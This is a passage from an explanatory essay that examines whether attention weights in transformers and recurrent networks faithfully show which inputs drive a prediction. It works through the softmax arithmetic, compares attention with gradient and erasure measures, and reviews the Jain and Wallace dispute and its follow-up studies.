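# Whether attention weights show what a transformer is attending to

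## What are attention weights, and what could they show?

A transformer is the type of neural network used in nearly all current large language models and in many systems that work on images, sound or scientific data. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the design for machine translation. The transformer's central operation, attention, combines information from different places in the input. For each place, the network computes attention weights, numbers between 0 and 1 that add up to 1, which set the proportion of information that place takes in from each place, including itself. Researchers often draw the weights as a heat map, with darker shading over the words or image regions that received more weight. Many take the map to show what the model was attending to, but researchers have disputed this since 2019.

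The input to a transformer is made up of tokens, which are words, parts of words, or small patches of an image. The network first turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers that depends only on the token and its place in the sequence. Jurafsky and Martin (2025), in *Speech and Language Processing*, give the example "The chicken didn't cross the road because it was too tired", where "it" means the chicken. If "tired" is replaced with "wide", "it" means the road. The initial vector for "it" is the same in both sentences, so the network has to use the other words to revise that vector, which it does in many steps, called layers. The vector for a position at a given layer is called its hidden state.

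### One attention head, step by step

An attention head is the part of a layer that computes one set of attention weights. The head multiplies each position's hidden state by three matrices learned in training, producing three shorter vectors called the query, the key and the value. It uses a position's query when that position takes in information. When other positions take in information, the head compares their queries with this position's key, and the value is passed on to them.

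To find how much position *i* should take from position *j*, the head computes the dot product of *i*'s query with *j*'s key (multiply matching entries, add up the results) and divides it by the square root of the vectors' length, written d_k. The result is a score, which can be any number at all. A function called softmax then turns the scores into weights, raising the constant *e* to the power of each score and dividing by the total:

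$$\alpha_{ij} = \frac{\exp(q_i \cdot k_j / \sqrt{d_k})}{\sum_m \exp(q_i \cdot k_m / \sqrt{d_k})}, \qquad \text{output}_i = \sum_j \alpha_{ij} v_j$$

Vaswani and colleagues write the same computation for all positions at once as softmax(QKᵀ/√d_k)V, where the matrices Q, K and V stack the query, key and value vectors.

Suppose an attention head is computing its output at "slept" in the three-token sequence "the cat slept". Its queries and keys have four entries, and the query of "slept" has a dot product of 4 with the key of "cat", 2 with its own key and 0 with the key of "the". Dividing by √4 gives scores of 2, 1 and 0. Their exponentials are 7.389, 2.718 and 1, and dividing each by their sum, 11.107, gives weights of 0.665 for "cat", 0.245 for "slept" and 0.090 for "the". If the value vectors are (1, 0) for "cat", (0, 1) for "slept" and (1, 1) for "the", the head's output at "slept" is 0.665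 × (1, 0) + 0.245 × (0, 1) + 0.090 × (1, 1), or (0.755, 0.335).

Weights of this sort are relative. Add 10 to all three scores and the weights stay exactly as they were; only the gaps between scores count, and a lead of one point multiplies a weight by 2.718. So the 0.665 on "cat" means that "cat" outscored two competitors in this head. It does not mean that "cat" matched the query well in any absolute sense. The division by √d_k matters too. Without it the scores would be 4, 2 and 0 and the weights 0.867, 0.117 and 0.016, a much more lopsided picture from the same queries and keys. (Vaswani and colleagues put the division in for the sake of training: they suspected that large scores leave softmax with gradients too small to learn from.)

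In a language model that writes from left to right, each position can draw only on itself and earlier positions. The designers set the scores of all later positions to minus infinity, which makes their weights 0 in a heat map.

### Heads, layers and the residual connection

Each layer has several heads, eight in the original transformer, and each head has its own matrices and so its own weights. At the same position, one head may put most of its weight on the previous word while another puts most of its weight on the subject of the sentence. Another matrix converts the heads' outputs back to the length of the hidden state.

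Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe an attention head as moving information from one position to another, and they show that this operation has two separate parts. The queries and keys determine where the information comes from, which is all that a heat map of attention weights shows. The value and output matrices determine what information moves and how it affects the receiving position.

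The layer adds the heads' output to the hidden state through a residual connection, so the hidden state for "slept" keeps its earlier content and gains something from "cat". Then a small feed-forward network, which processes each position separately, computes a further change, and a second residual connection adds that as well. The next layer starts from the sum. Vaswani and colleagues used six such layers to process the source sentence and six to generate the translation; Jurafsky and Martin give 12 to 96 or more for language models. After the last layer, the model converts the final hidden state into probabilities for the next token.

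From the second layer on, the hidden state at "slept" already contains some information from "cat". An attention weight on that position therefore applies to the mixture, although the heat map labels it "slept".

### Three readings of a heat map

People who publish a heat map of attention weights may be claiming any of three things, and they often do not say which.

The weakest is the *mixing claim*, that one position took in a given share of another position's value vector. It is true by construction, since the head multiplies the value vectors by these weights. Jurafsky and Martin's heat map for the chicken sentence has dark shading on "chicken" and "road" in the row for "it". They stay close to the arithmetic in explaining that the new vector for "it" draws most heavily on those two words. Nobody disputes claims like this, but they cover less than the heat map suggests. They describe only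 one head or an average of heads, in one layer, and the network has already mixed the contents of the positions.

The *responsibility claim* goes further. It is the claim that a heavily weighted token brought about the output, so the model would have answered differently if that token had been missing or different. *Attention is not Explanation* (Jain and Wallace, 2019), which opened the dispute, found that much of the literature implicitly assumed this without testing it. *LLMs Explain't* (2026) describes two assumptions behind the inference. One is that a high weight from one token to another means that the second token has a real influence on the representation or prediction at the first. The other is that the pattern of weights traces the flow of meaningful content through the network. Either assumption could be false even if the mixing claim is true, because much computation happens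 between a head's output and the model's answer.

Another claim, the *priority claim*, is that the model favoured some of its input over the rest in its later computation or behaviour. This is closest to the everyday sense of "attention" and to the sense used by psychologists, who measure attention by how much faster or more accurately people respond at a place they have been cued to. The input given priority can differ from the input responsible for the result. Someone searching a long contract for its termination date gives priority to every line with a number in it, but most of those lines contribute nothing to the answer, which may depend on a "not" that the reader only glanced at.

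### How the habit began

Researchers displayed attention weights before transformers existed. *Neural Machine Translation by Jointly Learning to Align and Translate* (Bahdanau, Cho and Bengio, 2014) addressed a weakness in the translation networks of the time, which encoded the whole source sentence as one fixed-length vector and did badly on long sentences. The paper's network kept one vector per source word and computed a new weighted average of these vectors for each word of the translation.

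Bahdanau and colleagues plotted the weights as a grid, with English along one side and French along the other. Most of the weight lay on the diagonal, except where the two languages order their words differently. When the network translated "European Economic Area", for example, the weight for "zone" skipped two words to "Area". For the "l'" of "l'homme", the network put weight on both "the" and "man", which is sensible because the form of the French article depends on the noun after it. The researchers took the grid to show which source positions "were considered more important" in producing each word.

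In translation, a bilingual person can check this reading by comparing the grid of attention weights with their own knowledge of which words correspond. Researchers also applied it to models that classify film reviews and tissue samples, where no such independent check exists. Vaswani and colleagues encouraged this reading a little by remarking that attention "could yield more interpretable models" and that many of their heads seemed to track the grammar and meaning of sentences.

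Despite seven years of criticism, some recent papers still claim, with little hedging, that attention weights show which parts of an input are responsible for a prediction. Pawar, Palshikar and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable Statute Prediction via Attention-based Model and LLM Prompting*, built a system that predicts which statutes apply to a legal case. For each statute, it computes attention weights over the sentences of the case description, then explains the prediction to a lawyer by showing the sentences that the weights mark as "most responsible" for it. In medicine, *Breast cancer recurrence risk prediction based on MIL* (2026) overlays attention scores on microscope slides and takes them to represent "the diagnostic importance of each region".

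Other recent work is more careful and shows why the three readings need separating. *Early Sepsis Detection Using Heterogeneous Structured ICU Data with Explainable Deep Learning* (2026) treats the weights as "an indicator of model focus rather than a direct measure of causal importance". This drops the responsibility claim but keeps the priority claim, which needs its own evidence. *Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026), a study of why telling a language model to avoid a word can backfire, makes only the mixing claim. It describes attention weights as a routing signal, "not a direct indicator of information use".

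### Faithful and plausible explanations

According to the responsibility claim, the heat map is an explanation, and explanations can be good in two different ways. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, call an explanation plausible if people find it convincing, and faithful if it accurately reflects the process by which the model reached its output. They think conflating the two is dangerous. Their example is a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation, and believes that the explanation describes how the model reached its prediction. Their "worst-case scenario" is an explanation that is plausible but unfaithful, which might be read to mean that it leaves the judge worse off than no explanation at all.

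A heat map can help its users without reflecting how the model works. Jacovi and Goldberg give the invented example of a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users will trust the model more when content words are highlighted, so they will make better decisions with the system than without it. Yet the highlighting has no connection with how the model computes anything. Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that human judgement has no place in a test of faithfulness, which rules out the most common defence of attention heat maps, that the shaded words make sense.

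Jacovi and Goldberg also warn against rejecting an explanation method just because it fails on some inputs. Any explanation simpler than the model loses information, so a determined critic can always find an input on which it misleads. They would rather ask how faithful a method is for a given model, task and type of input, and whether that is enough for the purpose. This seems the right standard for attention weights too, though it is harder to apply than a yes-or-no test.

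A heat map with one shade per word, whichever method produces it, treats each word's contribution as independent of the others, but in "not good" neither word contributes independently.

### Measuring importance by other means

Testing the responsibility claim takes some measure of a token's importance that does not come from the attention weights. Researchers have mostly used two.

A gradient is the rate at which the output changes when an input changes slightly. If a small change to the vector for "waste" changes a film review's predicted score a lot, "waste" has a large gradient. Changing a word can also change the attention weights, so Jain and Wallace held the weights fixed when they computed gradients, to isolate the effect of the words.

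Erasure is a blunter method in which experimenters remove or blank a token, run the model again, and record how much the output changes. Removing tokens one at a time is called leave-one-out. Erasure needs no access to the inside of the model. *VISTA* (2026) uses it to score tokens for any architecture by measuring how far each removal shifts the vector for the whole text. Erasure can also check a heat map, as Jacovi and Goldberg explain. The model's decision should change when the words the map marks as most relevant are removed, but not when the least relevant are.

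Gradients and leave-one-out are both imperfect measures of importance, as Jain and Wallace acknowledge. A gradient describes the effect of small changes and may mislead about large ones. If a review contains both "terrible" and "awful", erasing either word alone may leave the prediction unchanged, and leave-one-out will then score both as unimportant.

Comparing weights with these measures, and predictions with one another, takes three statistics:

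- *Rank correlation* (Kendall's τ) runs from −1 to 1 and reflects how often two measures put a pair of tokens in the same order; if attention ranks "cat" over "slept" over "the" and gradients rank "cat" over "the" over "slept", two pairs of three agree and τ is 0.33.
- *Total variation distance* between two predictions is half the sum of the absolute differences in probability, so moving from 90% positive to 80% positive is a distance of 0.1.
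- *Jensen-Shannon divergence* between two weightings averages how far each diverges from their midpoint, and runs from 0 for identical weightings to about 0.693 (the natural logarithm of 2) for weightings with no token in common.

For a sense of scale, swapping the weights of "cat" and "the" in the worked example, so that "the" gets 0.665, gives a divergence of about 0.25 from the original weighting.

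### Recurrent networks and transformers as test cases

The first experiments in the dispute mostly used recurrent networks rather than transformers. A recurrent network reads a text one token at a time and carries a running hidden state from each token to the next. Jain and Wallace drew their main conclusions from a common type, the LSTM, in a bidirectional form that reads the text once forwards and once backwards. A single attention layer on top gave each position one weight, used the weights to average the hidden states, and passed the average to a classifier. Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) replied in *Attention is not not Explanation* with experiments on the same design.

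This is in some ways the best case for reading attention weights as explanations. There is one set of weights, and everything the classifier receives has passed through it. A transformer has far more weights, and its residual connections carry each position's content around every attention layer. The film reviews that Jain and Wallace used average 179 tokens, so their network produced about 179 weights per review. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (Kadem and Zheng, 2026) counts 144 heads in BERT, an early transformer language model. Each head computes a weight for every pair of positions, so BERT would produce about 4.6 million weights for a review of average length.

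4.6 million numbers are too many to inspect one by one, so whoever draws the heat map has to select or average. *Decoding the Multimodal Maze* (2025), a review of explanation methods for models that combine text with images or other data, reports that using only the last layer is one of the most common choices, and that averaging over heads is also common. Two researchers could therefore draw different but equally correct maps from the same run of a model.

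In another respect, the recurrent network is the harder case. It carries information from word to word before the attention layer, so the hidden state at "was" may already hold much of what "waste" contributed, and the classifier may work with almost any weighting. In a transformer, only attention moves information between positions, so attention as a whole must matter to any transformer that uses context, even if particular weights do not. Hidden states mix information from different words in both designs, though in the transformer this affects attention only from the second layer onwards. Results from one design therefore need checking on the other, but for some time few people did this. Bibal, Cardon and colleagues, in *Is Attention Explanation?*, surveyed the literature that followed the 2019 papers and found only a few studies of attention as explanation in models with many heads.

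## Do attention weights agree with other measures of importance?

If a heavily weighted word caused a prediction, gradients and erasure should usually show that the same word was important. Jain and Wallace tested this on twelve datasets. Seven were for classification tasks, such as telling positive film reviews from negative ones, telling baseball posts from hockey posts, and deciding from a hospital discharge summary whether a patient had diabetes. Four were for question answering. The last was SNLI, where the network judged whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither.

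They also varied the encoder, which turns words into the hidden states that attention averages. Their main encoder was the bidirectional LSTM, whose hidden states carry information from the whole text. In a simpler encoder, which they call "average", each hidden state comes from only one word.

For every test input, they ranked the words by attention weight and by size of gradient, and computed Kendall's τ between the two rankings. They compared the weights with leave-one-out scores in the same way. These are some of the average correlations:

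| Dataset | Gradients, LSTM | Gradients, one-word encoder | Leave-one-out, LSTM |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB film reviews (negative) | 0.44 | 0.67 | 0.34 |
| 20 Newsgroups (baseball) | 0.07 | 0.79 | 0.06 |
| 20 Newsgroups (hockey) | 0.21 | 0.75 | 0.20 |
| Diabetes (positive) | 0.40 | 0.75 | 0.45 |
| CNN question answering | 0.24 | 0.50 | 0.20 |
| bAbI 2 (toy stories, two facts needed) | −0.02 | 0.68 | −0.01 |

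Ignoring ties, a τ of 0.44 means that attention weights and gradients rank two randomly chosen words in the same order about 72% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. At 0.07 the figure is about 54%, and at 0.79 it is about 90%. So the two measures usually agree to some extent with the LSTM, but on the baseball posts their agreement is only slightly better than chance.

The correlation may be weak partly because of the statistic used. In a review of 179 words, most words hardly matter, but Kendall's τ gives their order as much weight as the order of the important ones. *Towards Transparent and Explainable Attention Models* (Mohankumar, Nema and colleagues, 2020) used Pearson correlation instead, which depends on the sizes of the scores and so gives more influence to the few large ones. It reported a correlation of 0.80 between attention weights and gradients on IMDB, in a similar LSTM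 network. Jain and Wallace had anticipated the objection, arguing that noise from unimportant words should also lower the correlation between gradients and leave-one-out. Yet those two measures agreed with each other better than either agreed with attention, by 0.2 to 0.25 on average. This is reasonable evidence that attention is the outlier among the three measures, but it doesn't show how serious the disagreement is, and Jain and Wallace concede that how strong the correlation should be is subjective.

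### Why mixed hidden states weaken the correlation

The gap between the two encoders follows largely from the mathematics. For a yes-or-no task, the prediction is σ(θ · Σ α_s h_s), where h_s is the hidden state at position *s*, θ holds the classifier's learned parameters, and σ squashes the result to between 0 and 1. With the attention weights held fixed, the gradient for word *t* is

$$\frac{\partial \hat{y}}{\partial x_t} = \sigma' \sum_s \alpha_s \; \theta \cdot \frac{\partial h_s}{\partial x_t}$$

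The factor σ′ is the same for every word in the text, so it doesn't affect the ranking. With the one-word encoder, word *t* affects only its own hidden state, so its gradient has only one term, which is multiplied by the attention weight α_t. A larger weight therefore tends to mean a larger gradient by construction, and a correlation of 0.79 is weaker evidence that attention weights measure importance than it looks. With the LSTM, word *t* affects every hidden state, so its gradient sums contributions from positions throughout the text, each multiplied by that position's weight.

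Suppose a network puts a weight of 0.8 on "was" and 0.2 on "waste", but 70% of the hidden state at "was" comes from "waste". (Real LSTMs do not mix in such simple proportions.) Then "waste" supplies 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.76 of the average and "was" only 0.24. The heat map therefore ranks the two words in the wrong order, even though its weights are correct.

Mohankumar and colleagues tested this explanation by changing the hidden states. They measured how closely a text's hidden states align, on a scale where 1 means they all point in the same direction. Ordinary LSTMs scored between 0.43 and 0.77, far above the score for randomly oriented vectors. They then trained LSTMs with a penalty for alignment. On 20 Newsgroups, alignment fell from 0.77 to 0.15 and the Pearson correlation between attention and gradients rose from 0.72 to 0.96, while accuracy dropped from 93.6% to 91.0%. The correlation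 also rose on every other dataset except SNLI.

Mixing therefore explains much of the disagreement, but alignment alone does not predict where it occurs. The ordinary LSTM's hidden states were just as aligned on a set of tweets about drug side effects as on 20 Newsgroups, yet Jain and Wallace had found correlations of nearly 0.5 on the tweets. They suggest that a few words in those tweets are near-certain signs of a side effect and are easy to find with any measure.

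### Erasing items at the attention layer

A fairer test of attention might leave out the encoder, since it causes so much of the trouble. Serrano and Smith (2019) did this in *Is Attention Interpretable?* by running the encoder as usual, then setting one hidden state's attention weight to zero, rescaling the other weights to sum to 1, and passing the new average to the classifier. Without the rescaling, the average would shrink towards zero in a way that never occurred in the classifier's training.

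Serrano and Smith point out that ranking the items attention receives by their importance is easier than explaining the whole model. Those items may already be mixtures of many words, so the weights could rank them perfectly and still be a poor guide to which words mattered. If the weights rank the items badly, it is hard to see how they could do better on the original words, which lie further back in the computation.

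Serrano and Smith trained models to sort Yahoo questions by topic and to predict the star ratings of film, Amazon and Yelp reviews. Some models computed attention over all the words of a text. Others combined words into sentences and computed attention over the sentences. For these models, the researchers erased whole sentences.

Erasing the top-weighted item usually changed the output probabilities more than erasing a random one, and when it didn't, the two items tended to have similar weights. This suggests that attention weights reflect importance to some degree, but many pairs of items whose weights differed by as much as 0.4 had almost the same effect. Erasing a single item also seldom changed the model's decision. In the recurrent models with attention over sentences, neither erasure changed the decision in 84% to 90% of test documents, depending on the dataset. Only erasing the top-weighted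 sentence changed it in about 8% to 12% of documents, and only erasing the random sentence did in under 3%.

Redundancy probably explains part of this. A question about sport may mention sport in three sentences, any one of which is enough to classify it. Serrano and Smith therefore erased items cumulatively, starting from the top of a ranking, until the decision changed. A good ranking should get there quickly. They compared ranking by attention weight with random order and with ranking by gradient, which here means how fast the model's confidence in its decision changes as an attention weight changes. (They also tried multiplying weight by gradient, which often did slightly better than the gradient alone.)

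When items were removed in ranked order until the model's decision changed, ranking by attention weight worked better than random order but often worse than ranking by gradient. In ten of the 16 models with encoders, the gradient ranking needed fewer removals than the attention ranking for more than half of the test instances. In all 16, the instances where the gradient ranking needed fewer removals outnumbered those where the attention ranking did by at least 1.6 to 1. Even the best rankings often required removing a large fraction of the items, so an explanation that listed them would be very long.

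Decisions changed after far fewer erasures when the encoder mixed in only a word's near neighbours than when it was recurrent, and after fewer still when there was no encoder. Without an encoder, attention weights did about as well as gradients, or better. These results fit the idea that a recurrent encoder spreads the evidence from a few words across many hidden states, so no small set of them is indispensable.

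The result is better evidence against attention weights as a measure of importance than a low correlation would be, because both rankings were tested in the same practical way and one did better. However, the test measures only one kind of importance. Serrano and Smith acknowledge that they count an item as important if it supports the winning class, whereas an attention weight might also mark evidence for a class that lost.

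### What is wrong with gradients and erasure

Disagreement between attention and gradients is evidence that attention is unfaithful only if gradients are roughly right. Jain and Wallace do not treat gradients as ground truth, and gradients can be wrong for the review that contains both "terrible" and "awful". Suppose that an internal unit adds up the evidence from the two words but its output levels off at 1, and that each word supplies 2. The total is 4, so a small change to either word makes no difference and both gradients are zero. Deleting either word still leaves 2, so their leave-one-out scores are zero too. Yet deleting both words would turn the unit off. A network that put half its attention on each word would correctly reflect their importance, but would disagree with both measures. Gradients and leave-one-out scores can therefore agree because they fail in the same way.

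*The elephant in the interpretability room* (Bastings and Filippova, 2020) describes a remedy for gradients that have levelled off. The method, called integrated gradients, averages the gradients at small steps along a path from a blank input to the real one. In the example, the unit responds only during the first quarter of the path, so each word gets 2 × ¼ = 0.5, and the two scores add up to the unit's full output of 1. The drawback is that someone must choose what counts as blank.

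They also distinguish sensitivity from saliency. If a score is 5*a* + *b*, and in this input *a* is 0 and *b* is 3, the score is more sensitive to *a*, but its whole value comes from *b*. A plain gradient measures sensitivity. Multiplying it by the input gives saliency, which is the input's contribution to the score. This criticism does not apply to Jain and Wallace, whose formula amounts to the gradient multiplied by the word's vector.

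The problem with erasure is that a text with a word missing may look unlike anything in the training data, and the prediction may change for that reason alone. Basu and Chakraborty (2026), in *ICE*, measured how much this matters in seven language models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters. They kept the 20% of tokens that attention or gradients ranked highest and either deleted the rest or replaced them with tokens from other texts. Then they counted how often the chosen tokens preserved the prediction better than random sets of the same size, so chance is 50%.

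On a version of SNLI, attention in Llama 3.2 scored 86% with deletion and 43% with replacement. The same heat maps were therefore either very good or worse than random, depending on a choice that most studies treat as a detail. For Qwen 2.5 on the same task, both methods gave about 77%, which is much more convincing. On short film-review sentences, attention in GPT-2 scored from 43% to 73% depending on the wording of the prompt.

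Basu and Chakraborty's results also reverse Serrano and Smith's ranking in places. On the short film-review sentences, the words attention picked out preserved the prediction better than those gradients picked out. Gradients sometimes chose "a" and "movie" where attention chose "gorgeous" and "seductive", but the comparison rests on preserving the prediction, not on which words make more sense. The margins over chance were often small, and the attention scores were averages over all heads and layers, so particular heads might do better or worse.

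### When the other measures disagree with each other

Jain and Wallace's inference gets some of its force from the fact that gradients and leave-one-out agreed with each other while attention stood apart. Neely, Schouten and colleagues (2021), in *Order in the Court*, checked whether this held for newer measures and for a transformer. They used integrated gradients and four others:

- LIME masks random sets of words many times and fits a simple linear model to the results.
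- DeepLIFT compares each unit's activity with its activity on a blank input.
- Grad-SHAP and Deep-SHAP both approximate a token's Shapley value, its average effect over all the orders in which one could add the tokens.

With an LSTM network like Jain and Wallace's, the other measures again agreed more with one another (average τ of 0.43) than with attention (0.18). These averages leave out pairs that share most of their method. With DistilBERT, a small transformer, the other measures averaged only 0.11 with one another and 0.17 with attention. On IMDB reviews, the τ between integrated gradients and DeepLIFT was 0.73 for the LSTM and 0.14 for the transformer. So for the transformer, the other measures did not form a consensus against which to judge attention. Even if attention had matched one of them perfectly, it would have disagreed with most of the rest.

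This finding does not undermine the case against attention for the LSTM. However, most of the measures that agree for that model rely on gradients in some form, so they are hardly independent.

Neely and colleagues concluded that researchers should stop grading explanations by rank correlation. In a longer paper, *A Song of (Dis)agreement* (Neely, Schouten and colleagues, 2022), they add that there may be no single correct ranking. For example, if two words contradict each other across a pair of sentences, it is unclear which is more important. They also show a sentence in which nearly every method highlights "technically" and the heat maps look similar, yet the average τ is only 0.01. Their suggested alternative includes checking whether explanations match human intuition. This seems worse because, by Jacovi and Goldberg's argument, it would test whether an explanation is plausible rather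 than whether it is faithful.

Methods other than attention also disagree with each other, including on data other than text. *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022) reports that, for a network trained on COMPAS, a dataset about criminal reoffending, ten of 15 pairs of methods ranked the inputs in partly opposite orders for multiple cases. Attention can also agree relatively well with another method. In *Let's Agree to Disagree* (2024), a study of text summarization, attention and DeepLIFT had the highest rank correlation of any pair, at 0.64, while the correlation between attention and LIME was only 0.1.

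The methods disagree partly because they measure different things. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) argues that disagreement between methods is informative only if they share certain choices, including the quantity they explain and the blank input they use. Gradients and deletions can therefore differ and both be right. But some disagreement comes from bias in the methods. *Explanation Bias is a Product* (2025) compared six methods on two BERT-based classifiers to test whether the methods favour particular words or positions regardless of what the model relies on. Its tests included meaningless strings of full stops and commas.

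Even if no measure is a gold standard in general, a more specific question can have a definite answer. Serrano and Smith's ideal was the smallest set of items whose removal changes the decision. That is well defined, but finding it means trying every subset, and 20 items have more than a million subsets. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) requires faithful importance scores to predict the effects of a stated set of interventions to within a stated margin. It also requires the model's training to have covered inputs altered in those ways. It argues that gradients fail because the model's response to a tiny change need not match its response to the changes people care about.

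Leave-one-out suits the claim that a token was responsible for the output, because removing or changing the token tests that claim directly, provided the replacement is specified. In the "terrible" and "awful" example, leave-one-out correctly shows that neither word was necessary on its own. Showing that they mattered together takes a second experiment that removes both.

### Attention and deletion in larger language models

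In *Surrogate Fidelity*, Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues (2026) made this comparison for larger transformers while studying whether open models can help explain closed ones. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about short passages, they deleted one sentence of the prompt at a time and recorded how far the model's answer moved towards yes or no. They then compared these effects with the attention that open Llama and Qwen models gave each sentence.

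Attention weights, averaged over heads and layers, typically accounted for about 0.2% of the variation in deletion effects. On other benchmarks, the typical figure was at most about 5%. By comparison, deletion effects in one model typically accounted for 45% of the variation in another model's.

These comparisons mostly pair one model's attention with the effects of deletions in a different model. The mismatch probably matters little, because the open models had very similar attention patterns, with 90% of the variation typically shared. A more serious worry is that deleting a sentence can push the answer either way, but an attention weight cannot be negative. If heavily weighted sentences had large effects in both directions, the correlation could be close to zero even though the influential sentences had high attention weights. The result is strong evidence that attention weights do not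 predict which way a sentence pushes the answer, but weaker evidence that they fail to predict which sentences matter.

Chlenski and colleagues found that attention rollout, which combines the weights of successive layers, was nearly unrelated to average attention in the same models. Researchers therefore need to specify which measure of attention they are using before asking whether it agrees with another measure of importance.

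### Should other methods replace attention?

Bastings and Filippova think that much of this dispute is unnecessary. They observe that in most papers that use attention as an explanation, the goal is to find which input words mattered most to a prediction, and the implied user is a developer who needs a faithful answer. Researchers designed gradient-based methods, erasure and related techniques for this purpose. These methods typically follow the whole computation from input to output, whereas attention weights describe one point in the middle. Bastings and Filippova also suggest that if critics judge attention by comparing it with gradients, researchers could use the gradients instead.

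"The Elephant in the Interpretability Room" (Bastings and Filippova, 2020) argues that convenience is a poor reason to use attention, because computing a gradient takes only one line of code and one backward pass. It also cites work showing that saliency methods matched words between languages better than attention did, even in translation, where the habit of reading attention weights began.

Bibal and colleagues offer two replies. Models already use attention weights because they improve performance, so it would be useful if the weights could also explain the model. The debate has also prompted researchers to build models whose attention is more faithful, like the LSTMs with separated hidden states. These are reasons to keep working on attention, but they don't much help someone who has an ordinary model and wants to know which words it relied on.

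A better reply is that a method designed to measure importance may still do it badly. Bastings and Filippova admit that some saliency methods are unreliable, and they endorse none in particular. The later results from transformers make this problem more serious, since a developer who gives up attention must now choose among methods that barely agree. Bastings and Filippova still seem right to me about the goal when the question is only which inputs mattered. Unlike attention weights, deletion or replacement tests address that question directly when they are checked against random tokens and repeated with more than one kind of replacement.

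Their objection is limited to that question. They consider the role of attention inside a model, including what individual heads do, a legitimate subject of research, and they accept that attention can be useful to people with other goals. In one study they cite, people completed a task faster when they saw heat maps from a model whose attention was trained with human guidance.

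## If different weights give the same prediction, do the original weights explain it?

Besides comparing attention weights with gradients and erasure, Jain and Wallace ran a test that needs no second measure of importance. They changed the attention weights by hand, kept the rest of the network fixed, and checked whether the prediction changed. If a network classifies a film review as negative because most of its attention weight is on "waste", then moving that weight to other words should change the prediction. If the prediction stays the same, a heat map of the new weights is as plausible an explanation as the original heat map.

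Jain and Wallace's example is a review by someone who spent the film wondering whether to leave or go to sleep and called it a waste of time. The network gave the review a 1% chance of being positive, and its heat map highlighted "waste". They then found weights that highlighted "was" instead, and the output was still 1%. In a revised version of the paper, they make explicit the argument's premise that "waste" and "was" cannot both be responsible.

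### Shuffling the weights

In their simpler experiment, they ran the encoder once for each text, kept the hidden states, and randomly shuffled the attention weights across positions. They shuffled the weights 100 times per text and took the median change in the prediction, measured as total variation distance. For the film review, the median change in predicted probability was 0.006.

Shuffling nearly equal weights would barely change any network's prediction, so Jain and Wallace plotted the change in prediction against the largest weight in each text. For many texts with one heavily weighted word, the prediction stayed almost the same after a shuffle. The clearest exception was the diabetes task, where shuffling changed the output a lot when the network had predicted diabetes, probably because a few phrases in a discharge summary are near-certain signs of the disease. Wiegreffe and Pinter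 point out that, in the same plots, shuffling also changed predictions considerably for the questions about CNN news articles.

Vashishth, Upadhyay and colleagues (2019) followed up this difference between tasks in *Attention Interpretability Across NLP Tasks*. They measured how many percentage points of accuracy a recurrent network lost when they shuffled its attention weights, and when they gave every word an equal weight. SST consists of single sentences from film reviews, and the AG News task is to distinguish business stories from world news.

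| Dataset | Accuracy with learned weights | Change when shuffled | Change with equal weights imposed after training | Change with equal weights from the start of training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST | 83.4 | −1.7 | −0.8 | −1.0 |
| IMDB | 90.7 | −5.1 | −6.3 | −0.8 |
| AG News | 96.4 | −0.9 | −0.7 | −0.1 |
| SNLI | 75.7 | −41.0 | −42.9 | −41.8 |
| CNN question answering | 63.4 | −54.8 | −55.9 | −30.8 |
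| bAbI (toy stories, one fact needed) | 96.1 | −67.8 | −63.4 | −44.4 |

Shuffling the weights did little harm in the first three tasks, where the network reads one text, but it severely hurt performance in the others, where the network reads two, such as a question and a passage. It hurt translation as badly, cutting the score on one English-German dataset from 31.3 to 1.6.

Vashishth and colleagues attribute the contrast to what the weights depend on. When there is only one text, the network scores each hidden state on its own, and they argue that the weights then act as a gate, turning each input up or down. When there are two texts, the scores over the first also depend on the second. They conclude that weights from single-text tasks should not count as attention, and that Jain and Wallace's findings therefore do not carry over to other tasks. This definition excludes a little too much,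 since people publish attention heat maps for single-text tasks such as classifying film reviews.

Vashishth and colleagues describe a two-text network whose classifier receives only the weighted average of the first text's hidden states, so the second text can affect the answer only through the weights. Shuffling the weights therefore cuts the classifier off from the second text. When they did this, accuracy on SNLI fell to about 35%, close to what guessing among three labels would give. The drop shows that the network needed the information in the weights, but not that the most heavily weighted word was responsible for the answer.

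### Searching for the most different weights

Jain and Wallace's other experiment replaced chance with a search. For each text, they looked for the weights α̃ that were as far as possible from the original weights α while the prediction ŷ stayed within a tolerance ε:

$$\max_{\tilde\alpha}\ \mathrm{JSD}(\tilde\alpha,\alpha)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathrm{TVD}\big(\hat y(\tilde\alpha),\,\hat y(\alpha)\big)\le\varepsilon$$

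JSD is the Jensen-Shannon divergence (at most 0.693), and TVD is the total variation distance. The tolerance was 0.01 for classification and 0.05 for question answering, where the probability is spread over more possible answers. They searched for several such weightings at once and also rewarded them for differing from one another.

For many texts, the search ended near the maximum, with weights that hardly overlapped the originals. In Jain and Wallace's sample heat maps, the output changed by 0.001 for a sports post, 0.002 for an SNLI pair, 0.004 for a film review and 0.006 for a news story. The search was only slightly harder when the original weights were concentrated on a word or two. Diabetes was again the exception, but only for patients whom the network classed as diabetic. For the others, very different weights worked equally well. This makes sense because a single phrase can establish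 that a patient has diabetes, but not that a patient doesn't.

These results are less dramatic than they look, partly because the tolerance applies to the probability and not to the score from which the network computes it. A probability of 1% corresponds to a score of about −4.6. With a tolerance of 0.01, the alternative weights can produce any probability from 0 to 2%, which means any score below about −3.9, including −10 or −20. For a review at 50%, the same tolerance allows the score to move by only 0.04. The test is therefore very lenient when the predicted probability is close to 0 or 100%, as it was for the film review.

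Wiegreffe and Pinter also noticed that in the question-answering examples, the search had moved the weight to a different occurrence of the right word. In one toy story, John and Sandra both go to the garden, and the question is where Sandra is. Moving weight from one "garden" to the other changes the heat map but hardly changes the explanation of the answer.

### Wiegreffe and Pinter's two objections

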